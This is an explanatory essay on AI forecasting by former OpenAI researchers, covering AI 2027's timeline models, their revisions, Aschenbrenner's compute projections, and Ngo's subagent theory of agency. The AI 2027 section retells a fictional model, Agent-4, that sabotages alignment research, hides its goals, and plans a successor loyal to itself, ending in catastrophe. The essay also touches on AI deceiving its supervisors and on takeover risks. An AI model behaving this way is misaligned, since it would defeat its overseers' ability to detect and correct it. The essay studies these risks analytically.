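Daniel Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning in OpenAI's governance division, not on the Superalignment team. He quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it got close to AGI. He could say so in public because he refused to sign the exit contract. He then founded a nonprofit to forecast how AI will develop.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, the same month, and he published his own forecast in June 2024. Both men thought 2027 was a likely year for AI to become able to do an AI researcher's job. Superalignment's deadline was in the middle of that year.

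### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo was a forecaster before he joined OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years of AI, and promised a sequel. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, which limited what he could publish, and the sequel didn't appear. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, calls the 2021 forecast a "basically reasonable history" of what followed, but he isn't a neutral judge because he co-wrote the eventual sequel, *AI 2027*.

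Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, dates from October 2024 and was formerly called Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc, according to the wiki article *AI Futures Project*. It gets most of its money from one major individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. It lists a core team of seven, including Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions.

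In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and repeated the process. They drew on trends, expert comments, Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI, and wargames, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. The story first ended in disaster, so they added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

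A story has to pick one event where many were possible. The group also published separate forecasts with probabilities alongside its story, and these are easier to examine.

### When AI can do a programmer's work

The first forecast gives a date for a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the AI for every human engineer. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run.

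One of their two methods extends a trend that METR, an AI evaluation group, had found a month earlier. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and an AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months for six years.

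Lifland and Jurkovic used the stricter standard of 80% success. The best public model then had a horizon of 15 minutes, and they estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, because recent progress had been faster than the long trend. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half, or 250 working hours. Getting there from 15 minutes means multiplying by 1,000, which takes ten doublings:

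10 × 4.5 months = 45 months

But they thought it about as likely that the doublings would speed up, and in that case they made each one 10% shorter than the one before:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 29 months

They then added four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted 1.2 months because companies have better models than they release. Counting from March 2025, the inputs give these dates:

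| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 working hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | Early 2029 | Late 2027 |
| 20,000 working hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2028 |

The full model draws every input from a range and assumes that AI speeds up research along the way, so its dates were earlier. In April 2025 its median was 2027 for both men.

Their other method predicts when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. It then adds time to close the gaps between the benchmark and real work, which involves huge codebases, vague instructions and projects that depend on one another. Lifland trusted this method more. His median estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that took part, to about 75.

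The forecasters disagreed about how long AI would need to learn to do work without a score to check against. Jurkovic estimated three months, Lifland six and FutureSearch 18. The problem is similar to that of "hard fuzzy tasks", on which Leike's team at Anthropic later made little progress.

### From faster research to superintelligence

A superhuman coder would speed up the research that produces its successor. The forecast expresses this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which means improvements in how developers train and run models, not increases in the number of chips they use. Jurkovic's median was 5.5 and Lifland's was 8.5, so a year's worth of algorithmic progress would take roughly two months by Jurkovic's estimate and six weeks by Lifland's.

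Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from algorithms and half from more computing power. If algorithmic progress became 5.5 times as fast while computing power kept growing at the same rate, overall progress would be 3.25 times as fast.

The takeoff forecast covers the period from superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step, the group estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work at that stage. As the AI improves, the speedup grows and the later steps take less time. In the story, the whole process fits into 2027. The estimate depends heavily on numbers nobody has observed, since no human team has tried to get from a superhuman coder to a superintelligence.

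### Misalignment in the story

OpenBrain roughly follows Leike's plan for Superalignment, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. The plan fails with a model called Agent-4, which is better at research than any person and has goals that its training produced by accident. It does good work on capabilities, quietly sabotages alignment research that might expose it, and prepares to make its successor loyal to itself.

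Researchers find evidence of this, but it is inconclusive, the kind of result Leike had feared most. China is only a few months behind. In the "race" ending, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read.

The group did not think it could predict an AI's exact goals. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), another interview with Filan, Lifland recalled that the group gave the story's particular outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A reader can reject that outcome and still accept that an AI's goals might be wrong in some other way. The story's dates and its misalignment are also separate claims, since AI could arrive on schedule and be well behaved, or ten years late and still be misaligned like Agent-4.

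### Criticisms and revisions

The curve with shrinking doublings drew the most serious technical criticism. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of them takes only 45 months, so the forecast horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever it was at the start. If the best model of March 2025 could manage only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, reaching 250 hours would take more than two years longer with steady doubling, but only about seven months longer with the accelerating curve. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on how good AI is today.

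Lifland replied that the two inputs shouldn't vary independently, because anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also think acceleration less likely at that point. A reasonable argument for acceleration at longer horizons is that, for people, a two-month project isn't much harder than a one-month project, since both require the same ability to plan and correct mistakes, whereas going from one day to two may demand new skills. But Lifland and Jurkovic admitted that this might not hold for AI. The empirical evidence for acceleration was a faster trend since 2024, based on few data points.

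In May 2025 Lifland revised the model so that the chance of acceleration starts lower and grows with the horizon, which delayed his median forecast by five months. Accounting better for diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more research effort than the last, delayed it by another 13 months. In total, his time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and his median from the other method moved from December 2028 to March 2030. He and Kokotajlo offered one critic $500 for finding mistakes, but they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

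A year and a half is a large shift for corrections made within five weeks of publication. The shift doesn't refute the forecast, whose ranges spanned decades, but it means nobody should have treated the original medians as precise.

Others objected to the title of *AI 2027*. The LessWrong post *Comments on AI 2027* pointed out that the forecasters' own median dates were 2028, 2030 and 2033, so the warning might look false just before people needed it. An author replied that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's most likely single year, and that the forecasters with the 2033 median hadn't written the scenario. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. This is easy to misunderstand, and the group added an explanation to the website in November 2025. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch called 2027 "conceivable" but defended its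 own median of November 2033, while endorsing the method both groups had used.

By August 2026 the group had conceded much of the case against forecasting from time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and also used revenue.

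### Later dates and a score for 2025

The group's forecast dates moved later and then earlier again, and they don't all refer to the same milestone. One milestone is an automated coder, reached when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A harder one is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

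| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland) and 2033 (FutureSearch) |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Medians of 2029 (Kokotajlo) and the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

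According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the April change moved Kokotajlo's median forward by more than a year and Lifland's by a similar amount.

The predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025 were specific enough to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but they published the result for each one.

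- **Coding benchmark:** the story had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the story.
- **Training runs:** they estimated, with wide uncertainty, that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.
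- **Help with research:** AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the group had overestimated how much it was helping when the story began.

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's graph, which contained an error. The model was therefore more accurate than the graph, but most readers saw the graph.

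At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow, so they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Few forecasts were somewhat too fast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI experts and especially superforecasters, had expected too little. Heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. That supports a recent jump in speed, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes less time than the last.

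### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totaling about 165 pages. He argued that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

He measured progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or tenfold increases. By his count, companies were increasing the computing power used to train their best models by about half an OOM a year, and better algorithms were getting about half an OOM a year more out of the same computing power. Effective compute, which combines the two gains, was therefore growing by about one OOM a year.

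At that rate, effective compute would grow by four OOMs, or 10,000 times, in the four years after GPT-4's release in 2023. Aschenbrenner estimated three to six OOMs, with a best guess of about five. He put the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which also took four years, at 4.5 to 6 OOMs, so he expected another improvement of that size by the end of 2027.

He then added "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools, time to reason and the ability to act as an agent. He had no good way to measure these changes in orders of magnitude, but they have turned out to matter a great deal.

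The arithmetic is simple, but it gives only an amount of effective compute, not the jobs a model could do with it. To estimate those, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and asked what a similar jump would produce. Children's abilities develop together, whereas GPT-4 could pass law exams and fail at arithmetic, so the comparison does little to predict which parts of a researcher's job models will learn to do last. The *AI 2027* forecasts at least start from tasks that models have completed, and they give probabilities, which are easier to score than Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible".

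Aschenbrenner expected that once AI could do research, hundreds of millions of copies would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. His view of alignment was close to his old team's. He thought the problem was solvable and was optimistic about automating the research. But the speed frightened him, because a company under pressure from competitors might go in less than a year from systems it could supervise by familiar methods to systems it couldn't.

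Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo differ most on what to do about this. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to secure its laboratories, stay well ahead of China and eventually run the effort as a government project, partly so that its lead would give it time to work on safety. In *AI 2027*, people keep using Agent-4 because they fear losing the lead. Kokotajlo's group now wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

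### The fund and the question of interests

Around the time he published the essays, Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Daniel Gross, who cofounded SSI with Sutskever that month. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. It bought shares in companies that make chips or supply power and infrastructure for AI, and held a stake in Anthropic.

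He has a financial interest in his forecast, because he profits when investors believe it. If they expect demand for chips and electricity to grow tenfold, his shares rise, whether or not AI can do research by 2027. He also argued for a huge industrial build-out, which would enrich the same companies. But he reached his view before he had a fund, and investing based on it is some evidence that he believes it. The gains are weaker evidence that he is right, because spending on AI could raise his shares even if AI doesn't advance as he predicts. They also aren't evidence about alignment, since shareholders couldn't collect on a bet that ended in disaster.

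Kokotajlo has less to gain financially, having risked a fortune in OpenAI equity to keep his freedom to speak. But his nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, warns about fast AI progress and depends on donors who take that warning seriously. Its funding appeal on Manifund gave only a 25–50% chance that it would write new endings. One possibility was an ending with longer timelines, which the group said would show that it wasn't confident in AGI by 2027.

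### The measurements of November 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

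This changed the *AI 2027* group's minds more than anything else that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, this had been one of the measures that were behind the scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

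Their own model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. When they kept only the model's runs that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group was right to take the surprise seriously, but the model's poor prediction makes it an unreliable guide to the exact month.

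Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of research labour. Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs). If overall progress goes from one OOM a year to two, and chips still supply half an OOM, algorithms have to supply 1.5 instead of 0.5, or three times as much. Cotra puts this at two to three times, to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings her estimate to about ten times, close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff informally report.

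On these figures, algorithmic progress at Anthropic is two to three times as fast as before. Lifland and Jurkovic expected a superhuman coder to make it 5.5 or 8.5 times as fast, and Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decade of progress in a year means at least ten times. Neither forecast has come true yet, but AI has started to speed up AI research at about the time they all predicted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. The public case relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The figure falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores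 might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that other companies tune their models more to benchmarks. The result also depends partly on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration.

OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. Its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reported the 46% figure. Extended to October, the time-horizon calculation from April 2025 predicts 80% success on tasks of nearly five hours with steady doubling, and about nine hours with the accelerating curve.

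The two aren't directly comparable, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while OpenAI's come from its researchers' daily work. The *AI 2027* forecasters tried to estimate the effect of that difference by adding months for vague goals and missing feedback. If agents keep pace with the trend on METR's tasks but still fail at half of the shorter jobs that researchers give them, FutureSearch's longer allowance for messy work looks more sensible than it did in 2025. Aschenbrenner's count of OOMs doesn't include an adjustment for this difference.

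Neither measurement tests the two forecasts' claims about alignment. The break-in at Hugging Face came closest to a test, but as far as OpenAI has disclosed, its agents were only trying to finish a task. A long-term plan like Agent-4's to control its successor would be much harder to discover.

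## Independent philosophical work after OpenAI

Richard Ngo worked on forecasting at OpenAI too, but he now doubts that anyone has defined the subject well enough to forecast it precisely. In a podcast interview, he told the physicist Stephen Hsu that someone in 1500 couldn't have predicted the date of the Industrial Revolution, because they wouldn't have known what to look for. He thinks people forecasting "AGI" and "doom" have the same problem, and said that researchers who understood an AI catastrophe well enough to give its probability would be about halfway to preventing it. He still makes loose forecasts, and expects the length of time over which AI can match people at a task to grow gradually for another 10 to 15 years, slower than Kokotajlo's group expects.

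Ngo was a governance researcher and never belonged to the Superalignment team. Since leaving OpenAI, he has spent most of his time on the more basic question of what an intelligent agent is.

### Why Ngo left

Ngo first worked in AI as a research engineer at DeepMind, where he and Leike ran early RLHF experiments. He found his colleagues more confused than he had expected about what AGI meant and why it might threaten human survival, so he left for a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge. A year later Altman, who wanted an in-house futurist, contacted him on Facebook. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and met Altman regularly.

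Ngo resigned in November 2024, three weeks after Brundage announced his departure and OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness. Brundage had been his boss, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. In a message to colleagues, Ngo wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision. He had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. Those months included Altman's dismissal and return, the end of Superalignment and the dispute over exit contracts.

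Ngo also wrote that OpenAI seemed well on track to make AGI, but that he and others had gradually realised how much harder it was to help AGI "go well", as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission*. Leike had blamed the company's priorities when he resigned, whereas Ngo's complaint was partly about how hard the problem is, which would be no different at a company with better priorities. Ngo said he had really enjoyed his time at OpenAI and planned to do mostly independent research on governance and alignment.

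Ngo was more direct about OpenAI's leadership with Hsu. He said Altman has "a very earnest mode" and "a Machiavellian mode", and is so good at both that people are shocked when he switches. He also recalled employees arguing about the exit contracts. Some said the terms were fairly normal for a hedge fund, and others replied that OpenAI wasn't trying to be one. Ngo thinks the heads of AGI companies should meet unusually high standards if they believe they are about to gain an unusual amount of power.

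### Two theories of an agent

Ngo set out his theory in a 2025 essay, which he called a rough sketch of half-formed ideas. He begins with expected utility maximisation, the standard account of rational choice in economics. The agent's beliefs are probabilities, and its goals are utilities, numbers that measure how much it wants each outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

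The sum covers every possible outcome *o*, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total.

This works well for a single choice between fixed options. Ngo finds it much harder to apply to an agent that makes many choices and learns new concepts as it goes. The theory separates beliefs from goals, but he points out that real agents use the same concepts for both. For example, someone who wants to protect nature and then studies ecology will change their mind about what nature is, and so about what they are trying to protect.

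His other starting point is active inference, a neuroscience theory that describes the brain as a stack of layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the one below and receives an error signal when the prediction is wrong. The brain can remove the error by changing the prediction or by acting to make it true. For example, a person who strongly predicts that they will be holding a cup can remove the error by reaching for one. In this theory, a goal is a belief so hard to change that the agent acts to make it true instead.

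Ngo treats expected utility maximisation as a special case of active inference. Suppose an agent "predicts" that it will be warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. If each outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability, being warm has a utility of about −0.1 and being cold about −2.3. Leaving aside the value of gathering information, the agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

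Ngo thinks active inference lacks an account of conflict between goals inside one agent. For example, a person who wants to save money may hide a credit card from the part of themselves that likes shopping. Economists can model two people bargaining, but Ngo knows of no way to model two goals bargaining within an active inference agent, though he admits that his knowledge of the theory is incomplete. He wants a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries.

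### A coalition that tosses a coin

Ngo proposes that an agent is a coalition of smaller agents, or subagents, that compete and cooperate. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under assumptions that look reasonable, an agent made up of several expected utility maximisers must maximise a weighted average of their utilities. This is the usual way to combine such agents.

Ngo illustrates the difficulty with Alice and Bob, who both want cake. In a simplified version, there is one cake that they can't cut, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Let *p* be the chance that Alice gets it, and *w* the weight on her utility. The combined agent then maximises

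*w* · *p* + (1 − *w*) · (1 − *p*)

If *w* is above one-half, Alice always gets the cake, and if it is below one-half, Bob does. At exactly one-half, the agent doesn't care who gets it. If they instead choose *p* to maximise the product of their expected utilities, *p*(1 − *p*), they are using a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution.

| | Weighted average, *w* = 0.6 | Weighted average, *w* = 0.5 | Product |
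|---|---|---|---|
| Bob gets the cake | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alice gets the cake | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The product rule favours the coin toss over giving the cake to either person. No utility function over who gets the cake can rank the toss above both of those options, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs, and an average can't be higher than both. An economist could count "Alice gets the cake after a fair toss" as a separate outcome with its own utility. That fixes the formula by including the fair procedure in the outcome, but Ngo wants the theory to explain why the coalition needs such a procedure.

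The toss also has to be binding. If Alice wins and they apply the product rule again, handing her the cake scores 0 and another toss scores 0.25, so they would keep tossing forever. Scott Garrabrant, whose work on rationality Ngo builds on, argues that rational agents should be able to stick to an earlier agreement. He therefore rejects the independence axiom, the assumption in expected utility theory that rules out a preference for the toss. Ngo worries that Bob, having lost, gains nothing by keeping his word.

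He therefore wants coalitions to use incentive-compatible procedures, meaning that each member does best by following them. His favourite example is the rule for sharing a cake in which Alice cuts and Bob chooses. If she cuts it 70–30, Bob takes the larger piece, so her best cut is down the middle. Neither has to believe what the other says about their preferences. The rule works less well when their tastes differ. If Alice knows that Bob cares only about the icing, she can offer him slightly more than half of it and keep everything else.

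Ngo suggests that members should bargain over such procedures instead of over each decision, since they can't foresee every decision. He applies the same idea to beliefs. Suppose one subagent thinks rain is 60% likely and another says 20%. If the agent averages their answers, the first can claim 100% and move the result from 40% to 60%. A prediction market would make the first subagent bet on its claim and lose if it was wrong.

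### Objections and replies

Ngo has said that his theory is still "an interesting philosophical hypothesis" and needs much more mathematical structure to become a meaningful theory. He hopes it will eventually make new predictions about AI behaviour and explain known puzzles, such as the Waluigi effect, in which a chatbot trained to play one character starts acting like its opposite. Until it does, experiments can't provide strong evidence for or against it.

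Ngo has a plan for testing his theory. Once the mathematics exists, researchers would search a neural network for the patterns of interaction that the theory predicts between subagents, much as Burns used the rules of probability to search networks for beliefs. They would then map which subagents drive which behaviour and watch for unusual activity, including signs of lying. As an illustration, Ngo imagines explaining 80% of the variation in an AI's choices from its largest subagents, then 80% of the remainder from the level below, for a total of 96%. One reader expected current networks to be too messy to have such a structure.

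At Ngo's request, a fellow researcher responded to remarks Ngo had made at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University and offered counterexamples. A basic chess program searches possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula, so its beliefs and goals are separate and it has no subagents. The researcher also argued that if every agent consisted of smaller agents, the division would never end, and added that the best game-playing systems don't look like ten separate agents glued together.

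Ngo replied that the division stops at subagents with very simple jobs. A subagent that picks up a cup, for example, might have a utility of 1 for succeeding within a second, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. He thinks coalitions matter for agents that must learn new concepts in a complicated world. One subagent may propose a clever plan that another expects to fail, based on experience, even though it can't find a flaw in the plan's reasoning. He thinks a single planner can safely ignore such warnings only when it calculates as thoroughly as a top chess program does in chess, a level he places well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

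This reply makes the theory more plausible but narrower, since it no longer covers every agent. The critic later came to doubt that Bayesian probability, which the standard picture relies on, is a complete theory of intelligence, but he still wasn't convinced that coalitions were the right replacement.

Other readers questioned the cake example. If Alice values each additional cake equally, she should accept a gamble that gives her slightly more than twice as many cakes half the time. The combined agent could then give every cake to whichever of them is cheaper to supply. Ngo agreed and rewrote that part of the essay, but he answered that the deal fails once the members can't predict costs or trust each other. Economists tend to treat these problems as practical details, but he sees them as signs that the basic theory is missing something.

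His use of incentive compatibility also has a technical weakness. Under the revelation principle, a designer can turn a procedure that people lie to into an honest one by asking for their true preferences and doing the strategic lying for them. One commenter concluded that incentive compatibility therefore can't distinguish a coalition from any other group. *Hierarchical Agency*, another call for a scale-free theory, requires the whole to be the same kind of thing as its parts, so agents who vote and produce a contract don't qualify. Ngo hasn't clearly met this requirement. He acknowledges that a simple decision procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own, and he has looked to more complex procedures to supply them.

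Defenders of expected utility often cite coherence theorems, according to which, roughly, an agent either behaves as if it maximises a utility function or wastes resources it could have kept. *Why Subagents?* points out that the theorems differ in how they handle incomplete preferences, where an agent prefers neither of two situations. A coalition whose members each have a veto can easily have such preferences. It may refuse to swap situation A for B or B for A, because either trade would hurt a member. Nobody can trick it into a series of trades that leaves a member worse off, since that member would block the first bad one. A theorem that assumes complete preferences therefore excludes the case Ngo cares about. This answers the charge that coalitions must be irrational, but it gives no reason to think that real minds are coalitions.

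The most serious objection for AI safety came from a reader, who argued that developers want a powerful AI's goals to stay the same as it learns, and that the behaviour of competing subagents is hard to predict. Even a correct theory of coalitions might show only that the goals of an AI made up of subagents could shift whenever one subagent gained influence over the others.

### How his questions changed

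Before he left OpenAI, Ngo co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which argues that ordinary training could teach a network to deceive its supervisors and pursue goals they never intended. The paper largely assumes that an AI can have goals and focuses on how training might produce bad ones. In his later work, Ngo examines what it means for a network to have a goal, and whether several goals can bargain over which of them survive.

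Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* links the two questions by suggesting that bargaining between an AI's goals could affect how those goals develop. This requires subagents to have some awareness of their situation, which Ngo finds plausible for subagents as large as a worldview but less so for smaller ones.

Ngo's methods changed too. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, introduced him as the designer of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Ngo had included some work on the abstract theory of agents as a compromise, though he didn't think the direction was useful. He later changed his mind because he came to see the best of that research as a study of how idealised agents interact. He now mainly tries to extend existing mathematical theories. MATS's *Richard Ngo* lists him as an independent researcher interested in how subagents form larger agents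 and how those larger agents change their members' values.

Ngo continues to spend his remaining time on governance. In his interview with Hsu, he criticised people who try to make AI risk easier to accept by talking about bioweapons. He argued that the obvious way to keep AI away from terrorists is to concentrate control of it, but that this could make things worse if the danger is an AI takeover, because all the power would be in one place. He has also published *The Gentle Romance* (2025), a collection of 22 science fiction stories about AI.

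### Brundage's plans, and who pays

Brundage also left to work independently, but on policy. He wanted more freedom to publish and more time for issues that affect the whole industry, and he planned to start or join a nonprofit. His subjects included measuring and forecasting AI progress, regulating frontier AI and the technology's economic effects. He still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he expected to work on policy for the rest of his career because he thought the world still had a lot to do before it was ready for advanced AI.

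Policy research and independent theoretical work both have few paying customers. Kokotajlo's nonprofit depends on donors, and a policy nonprofit like the one Brundage planned would normally need them too. A theorist working alone, as Ngo does, has to find grants or live on savings and other income. Policy research gives donors a report or draft law to judge within a year or two, while a theory of agency may take much longer to produce anything an AI developer can use.
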